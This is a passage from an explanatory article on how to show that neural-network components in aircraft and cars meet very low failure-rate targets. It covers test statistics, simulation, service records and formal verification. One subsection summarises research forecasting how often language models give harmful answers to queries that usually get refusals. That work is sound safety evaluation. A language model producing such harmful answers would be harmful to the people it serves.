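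They took the averages from the validation set, which developers use to choose between models, and assumed for the sake of the example that a test set of a million images, which they had not collected, would give the same values. They also left out one runway where the errors were biased, probably because there was too little training data. The guarantee therefore illustrates a method but does not establish the system's performance.

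Even if there had really been a million images, they would have shown little about the rarest errors. The calculation puts limits on the average error and the spread, and it assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Under that distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations occurs about twice in a billion images. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their errors were roughly normal but differed from the curve mostly at the extremes, where a dangerously wrong position would lie. A million images contain too few extreme errors to show how large that difference is.

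Balduzzi and colleagues' flight tests in Florida in March 2021 provide more direct evidence, but they covered only two flights and eighteen approaches. The system generally performed well, including on some runways not in its training data. It briefly lost the runway during hard turns because the prototype computer could run the detector only every 1.4 seconds. On some approaches to an unfamiliar airport, it also detected a parallel runway and gave no guidance. On two approaches in the second flight, it tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The test version lacked a check for unfamiliar images, and the researchers say a later version recognises this situation and withholds guidance.

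Even eighteen approaches without a failure would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 15% of approaches fail. In the hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues described earlier, the network is allowed to miss the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. That requirement is fairly mild, but demonstrating that the network meets it would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss.

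Published scores for other networks are even harder to compare with a safety limit. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) describe a network they trained at Xwing to spot other aircraft, as a demonstration rather than a candidate for certification. It reached an average precision of 79% on 379 test images and did worse at longer range. Average precision summarises the balance between missed aircraft and false alarms over a range of settings, so 79% does not mean that the network was wrong 21% of the time. The score also does not show how many of the missed aircraft were close enough to risk a collision.

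To tell whether errors on individual images would cause a hazardous failure, engineers need to know how large the errors are, how long they last and what the aircraft is doing. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how errors in the runway's outline affect the estimated position. When the aircraft was lined up with the runway and within a kilometre of it, the errors hardly changed the estimated distance, altitude and glide slope. When it was farther away and higher, a small error in one of the angles could change the estimated altitude considerably.

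The consequences also depend on who is flying. When the system gives wrong guidance without flagging it, Balduzzi and colleagues rate the error as major if a pilot is watching the runway and catastrophic if the system lands the aircraft itself. The limit for such errors is therefore 10⁻⁵ per flight hour in the first case and 10⁻⁹ in the second.

In a thesis, Dalla Corte proposes relating error more closely to failure by measuring an "exceedance rate", the share of examples on which the error is larger than a safety threshold. Unlike an average error, this rate does not count harmless errors. Treating it as a failure probability requires assuming that the data are complete and representative, that the labels are accurate, that the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same over time, and that exceeding the threshold really is a failure. Dalla Corte leaves the conversion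 to a failure probability per flight hour for future work.

Galibert and colleagues raise a related problem with a network for detecting damage in photographs of aircraft. Its target was 95% accuracy, and they ask what that means and how the 5% of errors would be distributed. If lightning strikes caused 5% of the damage, a network that missed all the lightning damage could still meet the target.

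### Fewer independent examples than images

The calculation for 3 million images assumes that every image is an independent draw. Developers usually take their images from video, where neighbouring images are nearly identical. If errors stay correlated for three seconds and the camera takes ten images per second, 30 consecutive images provide about as much information as one independent image. A continuous recording of 3 million images is then equivalent to roughly 100,000 independent ones, and can show that the error rate is below about one in 33,000 instead of one in a million.

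Three seconds is also too short to capture everything that images have in common. All the images from one approach show the same runway, in the same weather, through the same camera. On the runway that Balduzzi and colleagues left out, the errors were biased throughout, and averaging over another thousand images of it would not have removed the bias. If a developer wants to know how the network will perform on unfamiliar runways, the relevant sample size is the number of runways. Even if the network has no trouble on 100 randomly chosen runways, it could still have trouble on 3% of the others.

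Correlated images can also make a test too easy. If developers shuffle the images from a video before splitting them into training and test sets, almost every test image will have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a network can do well by memorizing it. Gariel and colleagues therefore want certification data to be collected at least on separate flights, and preferably by an independent party.

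### Rare conditions

A representative test set contains dangerous conditions in the same small proportions as the operational domain. If one image in 10,000 shows a runway in blowing snow, a test set of 3 million has about 300 such images. Getting all 300 right shows only that the error rate in blowing snow is below 1%.

Rarer conditions may not appear at all. A condition that affects one image in 10 million has a 74% chance of being absent from the 3 million test images. But an aircraft processing ten images per second would meet it every 278 hours on average. If the network always failed in that condition, it could pass the test without an error and then fail in service within weeks.

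Developers can deliberately collect more images of a rare condition. With 300,000 error-free images of blowing snow, the error rate in snow is below one in 100,000. Since snow appears in one image in 10,000, errors in snow affect fewer than one in a billion images overall. Targeted collection therefore helps, but it requires a reliable estimate of how common snow is, and developers must repeat it for every other condition that matters, including those nobody has listed.

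The relevant conditions may be too dangerous to fly in. Balduzzi and colleagues found few or no images from approaches that were both steep and far off to one side, or from positions close to the runway but at a wide angle to it. They attribute these gaps to the danger of flying there. A landing system may need to work in these positions after something else has gone wrong. Developers can fill the gaps with altered or simulated images, but must then show that results on those images also hold for real ones.

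### Labels and repeated tests

An accurate error count depends on accurate labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network appears to make 100 errors in 100,000 images. Reviewers can correct most of these by rechecking every image where the network and the label disagree. They have no reason to recheck images where the two agree, even though both may be wrong. Such shared mistakes are likely if the same annotators labelled the training images. An annotator who mistakes a certain kind of taxiway for a runway teaches the network to do the same, and its wrong answers then match the test labels and are scored as correct.

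Measuring instruments have similar limits. In the Florida tests, Balduzzi and colleagues compared the system's position with GPS, which they assumed was accurate to about 10 metres. They note that GPS error may explain some of the differences. Gariel and colleagues labelled other aircraft automatically, using radar and the positions that the aircraft broadcast. The quality of these labels varied, and people could correct them afterwards.

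Using a test set repeatedly also weakens it. Suppose a developer tries 20 networks that each get exactly one image in a million wrong. Each has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3 million images without an error, so if their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer plans for 20 attempts, doubling the test set to about 6 million images is enough to restore the original confidence.

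That correction works only if someone counts the attempts. Developers may look at the errors, collect similar images, retrain and test again, until the test set has in effect become training data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, allows developers to test several models on the same set, but warns that without careful control this will invalidate the guarantee about new data.

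Some evidence suggests that reusing a test set does less harm than one might fear. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two photograph collections that researchers had used as tests for nearly a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing networks were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points for one collection and 11 to 14 points for the other, ImageNet. But networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. Recent improvements should have shrunk or vanished on the new images if researchers had merely tuned their networks to the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

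### When service differs from the test

Their result is more worrying as evidence about distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in development and those in service. They tried to reproduce the old test sets, but small differences in how people selected photographs lowered accuracy on ImageNet by more than ten points. Chance alone would explain about one point. An aircraft maker has less control over the inputs, because airports repaint markings, replace lamps and put up buildings, and airlines fly to places that the developers never visited.

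The second Florida flight continued past sunset, outside the conditions for which Daedalean had designed its system. FAA pilots reported that they could see the runway when the system could not detect it. The camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its images darker than the pilots' view. Daylight testing would not have revealed this limitation.

The limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, allows almost no difference between test data and service data. Suppose a network is perfect on every kind of image in its test set but always fails dangerously on one kind that is missing. The network would stay below the limit only if the missing kind appeared less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can compare test data with service data closely enough to confirm this without first recording billions of hours of service.

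Two networks with the same test score can also react differently to the same shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on degraded images, such as pixelated ones. Several rules fit the training data, and the random numbers determined which one each network learned. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification.

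Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images had shown the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon is shaped rather like a cone. A rule based on the whole helicopter and a rule based on a triangle would both do well on further images of the R66, so a test set of such images could not show which rule the network had learned.

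Networks of the same design also seemed to differ in Daedalean's landing system. The system combines several that began training with different weights, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues expected such similar networks to disagree too little, but the networks disagreed more than their errors warranted, which may point to instability. A maker that retrains a network therefore cannot assume that a new version with the same test score will behave the same way in fog or low sun.

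### Do the data cover the operational domain?

Developers try to prevent surprises by defining the operational domain in detail and checking their data against it. EASA makes this definition central to its guidance on learned components. But *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA specifies properties for the definition but not a format or method.

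To extend the previous section's count of combinations to continuous quantities such as distance and angle, developers usually divide each range into intervals. They then count how many combinations of intervals, called cells, contain at least one image. Balduzzi and colleagues divided three measures of the aircraft's position into ten intervals each, and about 700 of the 1,000 cells contained data.

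The percentage of cells a dataset covers depends on how finely someone divides the ranges. With one interval for each measure, there is a single cell, and any dataset covers it. Three more factors with ten intervals each would raise the number of cells from 1,000 to a million, and a million images would then average only one per cell. One correct answer in a cell shows, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate there is below 95%. To show that the error rate is below one in a million in each of the original 1,000 cells, a developer would need 3 billion independent images.

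Developers call a dataset complete if it has some data in every cell of the domain, and representative if it also matches how often each condition occurs in service. They can compare the dataset's distributions of known factors with weather records or flight data. Matching each factor separately is not enough, because a dataset could have the right shares of wet runways and low sun without containing any wet runways in low sun.

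Other methods find patterns in the images themselves, so developers do not have to list every factor. An algorithm can reduce each image to a few numbers that capture most of the variation among images, and developers can look for combinations of values that are common in service images but scarce in test images. This needs no labels, so it can use far more images than training does. But the numbers are harder to interpret than "distance" or "weather", and the reduction may discard a small detail that affects the network's output.

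Galibert and colleagues reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for judging whether data are complete and representative, and tested the most promising. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect this judgment, but no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. They found the overall results encouraging and rejected few methods, but concluded that experts must interpret the output and that no single method is enough.

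Developers can also check which parts of an image a network uses. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares of runway images and recorded how much each change affected the network's answer. The resulting heatmaps can reveal when a network relies on a building beside the runway. The researchers consider the heatmaps evidence that a network uses the right features in the images examined, but say that this evidence cannot provide certainty about other images.

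## Can faster testing or service experience fill the gap?

Developers who cannot collect enough real images could test faster in a simulator, or put the component into service and count its failures. Butler and Finelli describe one case where faster testing works. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure at Butler and Finelli's target failure rate falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years.

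### Components that answer once a day

The wait is shorter for a slow program because it receives few inputs per hour of service, so testers have fewer to run. The second column below gives Butler and Finelli's figures for a test time of 0.1 seconds per input. The third converts them to the aviation ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, assuming a test without failures and 95% confidence.

| Inputs in service | Expected wait for a failure, 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission | Failure-free testing needed, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
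|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years | 342,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years | 570 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years | 9.5 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years | 145 days |

Butler and Finelli consider these figures optimistic. Slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers must also check whether each answer is right. Testers also cannot choose the input rate.

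A learned component resembles this exception if it runs rarely and a computer can generate both its inputs and the right answers. The small network that Luettig and colleagues built to identify coloured lights from their voltages nearly meets these conditions. If it ran once a day, the 145 days of testing would use about 125 million sets of voltages, which an electrical model of the lights could supply. The network that looks for damage in photographs of aircraft also runs rarely, but somebody would have to take and label 125 million photographs for the same test.

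A runway-finding network processes far more inputs, though only during approaches. If an aircraft makes one five-minute approach every two flight hours, three billion flight hours contain 1.5 billion approaches, or 4.5 trillion images at ten per second. A processor that could generate and check 1,000 images per second would take about 140 years to test them all, and 1,000 such processors would take 52 days. This would be expensive but feasible. It is harder to establish that simulated approaches are good enough evidence of how the network would perform in real ones.

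### Making rare failures common

Most simulations of realistic systems run much more slowly than that, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer runs. These methods start with a disturbance model, which gives the probability of everything that might upset the system, such as gusts, glare and sensor noise. According to an explainer from the Stanford AI Lab, engineers can build this model from expert knowledge or real-world data. The explainer distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the third gives a failure probability to compare with 10⁻⁹.

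The simplest way to estimate the probability of failure is to sample disturbances as often as they naturally occur, run the simulator, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If the probability is one in a billion, the first failure takes about a billion runs on average, and an estimate based on that one failure is very rough. Reaching 100 failures takes about 100 billion runs. Chance typically shifts a count of 100 by about 10, so the estimate is then accurate to about 10%. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025) illustrates the scale of aircraft-level testing with 16 simulations that run in parallel for five years.

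Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Consider a landing that fails only when a violent gust coincides with blinding low sun. If the gust occurs on one approach in 100,000 and the sun on one in 10,000, independently of each other, the landing fails once in a billion approaches. The tester sets the simulator to produce each condition in half of the runs, so that a quarter of the runs fail. Each failure then counts with a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability in the simulator:

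weight = (10⁻⁵ / 0.5) × (10⁻⁴ / 0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁹

If 75 of 300 runs fail, the estimated failure probability is 75 × 4 × 10⁻⁹ / 300 = 10⁻⁹. This estimate is as accurate as one from 100 billion ordinary runs.

The saving is so large because the tester already knew what makes the landing fail. In practice testers have to discover this, and most of the research is about how to do it.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

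Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to search for failures. At each time step of a simulated flight, the program chooses a disturbance. It receives a reward if the aircraft fails and a penalty for improbable disturbances, so over many flights it learns to cause failures with the most probable combinations of disturbances it can find. For example, a crash that requires ten gusts, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A crash that requires two gusts, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the program would favour the second.

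Engineers can learn a lot from such a crash and can often fix its cause. The crash also shows that the failure probability is at least one in a million, but it does not give an upper limit, because there may be many other ways to crash. Finding no crash does not give an upper limit either, because the search may have been done badly. Durand and colleagues add that the method works only for systems that make a sequence of decisions, and that nobody had extended it to networks that process single images.

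Several newer methods combine the search for failures with an estimate of their probability. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, run the simulator at a few points in the operational domain and fit a fast statistical model that predicts where the system will fail. They use its predictions to choose where to run the simulator next. After enough rounds, they apply importance sampling to the statistical model to estimate the failure probability. Durand and colleagues build their proposal for certifying learned components on this method and report that it worked on a simulated camera-based landing. But the method describes the operational domain by a list of parameters, so it cannot explore anything missing from the list.

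In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn that probabilities from an accelerated search may be misleading. Their later method, RL-MCMC (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025), generates rare failures and estimates how likely each kind is. It combines reinforcement learning with a Markov chain, which starts from one case and makes repeated random changes, accepting or rejecting each so that more likely cases turn up more often. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers failure search and probability estimation alongside mathematical proof and monitoring. MIT Press planned to release it in November 2026.

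### A car among dangerous drivers

In the best-known demonstration of these methods, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues built simulated traffic from records of ordinary driving. They trained a network to decide when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Otherwise, the vehicles drove as they do in the records.

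Training such a network is difficult because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and those moments add noise but no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted them, more than 99% of the time steps, and joined the remaining critical moments together.

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests in natural traffic and 3.2 of every 1,000 tests among the trained vehicles. To estimate the natural crash rate to within 30%, Feng and colleagues needed 190 million tests in natural traffic but only 91,000 with the trained vehicles, about 2,100 times fewer. The saving was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes carried different weights, and a few heavily weighted ones had a large effect on the estimate. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

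The researchers also drove a real car around two test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculate that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. Not every system allows such a large reduction. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and Sinha tested a complete driving system, including its deep-learning perception, and reduced the number of runs by a factor of only 2 to 20 compared with ordinary sampling.

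Feng and colleagues could check their estimate because they had also run 234 million tests in natural traffic. From those tests, they could also tell that another version of their training method underestimated the crash rate. Checking the estimate for a one-in-a-billion failure to the same accuracy would take about 30 billion ordinary runs, which is the kind of testing the method is meant to avoid.

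### What the simulator leaves out

An accelerated search can miss a whole class of failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with two inputs and three separate regions in which the system fails. Some existing methods miss the third region and so give the wrong failure probability. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) studies a similar problem and finds that the errors of two existing methods tend to grow as failures become rarer and with fewer runs. Both papers offer methods that find all three regions, but the researchers already knew there were three and could draw them on a graph. A component that takes a small grey camera image has 10,000 inputs, and nobody knows how many failure regions it has.

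In the landing example, suppose the network also fails when a certain pattern of lights appears on a wet taxiway, which happens on one approach in 100 million. The true failure probability is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times the estimate. If the simulator cannot render those lights, it will never show the failure. If it can, but includes them only at their natural frequency, the chance that they appear in 300 runs is about three in a million. In this second case, importance sampling is still correct on average, because the rare campaigns that include the lights can produce estimates of around 1%, which offset the underestimates from the others. But almost every tester would report 10⁻⁹ with a stated error of 10%.

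Daedalean's system mistook a river for a runway. Simulation could have found this failure only if someone had included rivers with two bridges in the right places. Feng and colleagues say their tests mainly cover moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and leave other conditions, such as weather, for later work.

The frequencies in the disturbance model can also be wrong. The landing example assumes that gusts and low sun are independent. If a tenth of violent gusts came during evening storms, while the sun was low and bright, the two would coincide once in a million approaches instead of once in a billion. More simulator runs would not reveal this mistake, because every run uses the same assumption.

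Durand and colleagues want developers to validate any simulator through flight tests, because a network may react to differences between generated and real images. But those flight tests face the same statistical limits that simulation was supposed to avoid. If developers compare 30,000 real approaches with their simulated versions and find no important difference, they can be 95% confident that such differences affect fewer than one approach in 10,000. In the worst case, the network fails on every approach that the simulator gets wrong, so a simulated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would support a claim of only about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Simulation can show that a system is unsafe much faster than flying can, but to claim that it is safe to 10⁻⁹, developers need independent reasons to trust the simulator to that level.

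### Extending a curve beyond the data

Test results usually contain more information than whether each answer was right or wrong. If developers measure how close each answer came to failing, they can fit a curve to the worst results and extend it to rarer ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to do this for language models, which may answer billions of queries in service after being tested on a few thousand.

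A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each is, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer scores.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 1.8%. The value of −ln *p* is 8 for the first and 4 for the second. If the points follow a straight line, this value halves again with each further factor of ten, to 2 for one query in 10,000 (a *p* of 14%) and 1 for one in 100,000 (a *p* of 37%). Developers who had tested only 1,000 queries, none with a *p* much above 2%, would therefore expect a service of 100,000 queries to include one that produces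 a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they had used, because checking a longer forecast would have cost too much. They did not study distribution shift, and they note that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test.

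The accuracy of these forecasts depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The straight line relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and predicts this kind of tail for many distributions, though not all. Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores. When they forecast how often a query would exceed a danger threshold that no test query had reached, the straight line was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the log-normal curve by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000.

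For the runway-finding network, the developer would have to extend the curve much further. Suppose that an error of more than eight standard deviations is catastrophic, and that a million test images show errors beyond 3.9 standard deviations once in 10,000 images and beyond 4.9 once in a million. Three common curves pass through both points:

| Shape of the tail | Predicted rate beyond 8 standard deviations | Compared with the limit of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image |
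|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 22 times lower |
| Exponential | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 22 times higher |
| Power law | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1,800 times higher |

Whether the network passed would depend on which curve the developer chose, and a million images are not enough to show which curve is correct. The normal curve is the most convenient but also the least safe, because the errors of Daedalean's system departed from it at the extremes.

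Any such curve also assumes that rare failures are larger versions of common errors. The river was a different kind of error from mismeasuring a runway, and no curve fitted to measurement errors would have predicted it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast risk on unseen queries. It calculates the risk over many queries by multiplying the probabilities for single ones. This requires the queries to be independent, but successive images from an aircraft's camera are not independent.

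### The record on the roads

Service experience avoids most of these problems because the inputs are real. The question is how much of it developers can collect. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. The calculation is the one for failure-free hours, with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

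3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) made a similar calculation from New York taxi records and arrived at 401 million miles without a fatal or critical crash. They considered even that figure optimistic because it assumes the test miles are representative and faults appear independently.

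Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now nearly covered the first distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent than with human drivers. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. For targets of this size, service experience can provide strong evidence about a system that depends heavily on learned components.

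Service experience cannot yet fill the gap for deaths alone, which Waymo does not report separately because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo also acknowledges other limits to the comparison. It covers only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, and Waymo corrects for this in only one category. Analysts further object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

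As indirect evidence about deaths, Waymo cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the reconstructions contain only crashes that people had, so they cannot include crashes caused by mistakes a human driver would never make, such as misidentifying a traffic cone as a helicopter.

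To compare road deaths with aviation's target, one has to convert miles to hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour,

1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 25 miles per hour ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

The road figure is about 270 times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure condition. The two are not quite comparable, because the road figure counts deaths from every cause, while the ceiling applies to one of perhaps a hundred failure conditions on an aircraft. The combined allowance for those conditions is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a little over a third of the road figure, although a single such failure could kill hundreds of people. A learned component whose errors could destroy an aircraft would still have to meet the ceiling for its own failure condition.

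At the same speed, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to 11 million hours. The ceiling requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or 75 billion miles. Quartz put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, it would need about 370 more years to reach 75 billion. The fleet is growing, which will shorten that time, but it would have to grow enormously to reach the target within the life of any one design.

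### Evidence that arrives after the risk

Passengers and other road users bear the risk while this evidence accumulates. If a component on every large commercial jet had a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the ceiling, the world fleet would fly for an average of about 15 months before the first crash. It would have an average of 30 crashes in the 3 billion hours needed to demonstrate the ceiling. An authority would ground the aircraft long before then, but only after accidents that the evidence was supposed to rule out. For the reasons given earlier, bootstrapping does little to help with a learned component.

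Airlines could avoid the risk by carrying the component without connecting it to the controls, and comparing its answers with what the pilots and other instruments did. This would be a good way to discover conditions that nobody had listed, but it would not reduce the 3 billion hours needed or show what would have happened if the aircraft had followed the component's answers.

Software updates make the record harder to use. An airliner's software may stay the same for years, but a company still improving a learned driving system wants to retrain it often, and retraining can change answers that nobody meant to change. Waymo's statistics combine all its software releases, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. If a company replaced its software every three months and drove 50 million miles in that time, a record of no deaths for one version would show only that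 it causes fewer than 6 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

Waymo defends pooling data across software versions as normal practice in road-safety research, where studies often combine data on a technology from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much harm Waymo's cars have prevented so far. The pooled record is also some evidence that the company's development process tends to produce safe versions. But one bad update would barely affect the total at first, and the record cannot show that the next version will be as good as the last.

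Waymo therefore does not approve new releases based on their mileage. It evaluates each candidate against separate acceptance criteria before release and treats road statistics as a later check on that process. It was also cautious when it moved its driving system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. In July 2026, Waymo announced that these cars had begun driving autonomously with a specialist on board, to validate the technology before they carried passengers without one.

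## Can a learned component be proved safe instead?

Test sets, simulators and service records check only a sample of a network's possible inputs. But engineers know every weight of a frozen model and every step of its arithmetic, so they can use formal verification to calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, and it doesn't require the three billion hours because it doesn't depend on counting failures.

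### Two heights and two units

Suppose a tiny network receives the heights of two aircraft, *a* and *b*, in feet, and has learned to estimate the vertical distance between them. It has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), the kind of neuron used in the horn network. A ReLU outputs zero when its total is negative.

first unit: ReLU(*a* − *b*)

second unit: ReLU(*b* − *a*)

output: first unit + second unit

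An engineer wants to prove that the output is at least 500 feet whenever *a* is between 800 and 1,000 feet and *b* is between 100 and 300. Bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network, layer by layer. The lowest value of *a* − *b* is 800 − 300 = 500, and the highest is 1,000 − 100 = 900, so the first unit outputs between 500 and 900. The value of *b* − *a* is always negative, so the second unit outputs zero. The network's output therefore lies between 500 and 900 feet, which proves that it is never below 500. Testing every combination of whole-number heights would take 40,401 runs and would still leave out fractional heights such as 850.5 feet.

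Simple bounds work less well over larger ranges. Suppose both aircraft can be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 feet, and the engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1,500. Each unit can now output anything from 0 to 1,000, so the upper bound on their sum is 2,000. The property is true, but this bound is too loose to prove it. An output of 2,000 is impossible because each aircraft would have to be 1,000 feet above the other.

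Branching solves the problem by splitting it into cases. If *a* is at least *b*, the second unit outputs zero and the output is *a* − *b*, which is at most 1,000. If *a* is less than *b*, the first unit outputs zero and the output is *b* − *a*, again at most 1,000. In each case the network is a linear formula, so a standard method can find its exact maximum. If that maximum exceeded the limit, the same calculation would give the heights that caused it. Given enough time, branching therefore ends in either a proof or a counterexample.

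Verification can take a very long time. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a network with *n* ReLUs can require checking 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every such problem.

Practical tools reduce the branching by using better bounds. When a unit's total *z* lies between −1,000 and 1,000, its output never exceeds (*z* + 1,000) / 2. Adding this limit for the two units gives

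(*a* − *b* + 1,000) / 2 + (*b* − *a* + 1,000) / 2 = 1,000

The heights cancel, and the engineer gets the exact maximum without branching. In larger networks these sloping bounds are usually still too loose, so the tools combine them with branching on selected units.

### A two-gigabyte table in three megabytes

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn, is the aviation example researchers have studied most. The related system for airliners, ACAS Xa, gained approval for European airspace in March 2025 and is in service, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

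The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Julian (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describes how neural networks can approximate such a table in a thousandth of the space. The early prototype that Katz and colleagues examined has 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

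Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

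Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have and checked them with a program called Reluplex. Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLUs, then repairs units whose values are inconsistent with them. It branches on a unit only after repairing it several times. The table shows seven of the ten properties, with the total computing time for each.

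| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 and 3 |
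| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | timed out |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Counterexample for 1 network | 11 |

Reluplex also proved the remaining three, each for a single network, in 5 to 50 hours. For the slowest property in the table, it needed an average of about 37,000 branches per network, out of a theoretical 10⁹⁰.

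The counterexamples needed interpretation. The researchers judged the behaviour of the 35 networks acceptable because the networks had a strong bias towards repeating the previous advice, even for a distant intruder. The counterexample in the last row was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 186 combinations of these networks and properties, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. They also settled the property on which Reluplex had timed out.

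### From good advice to avoided collisions

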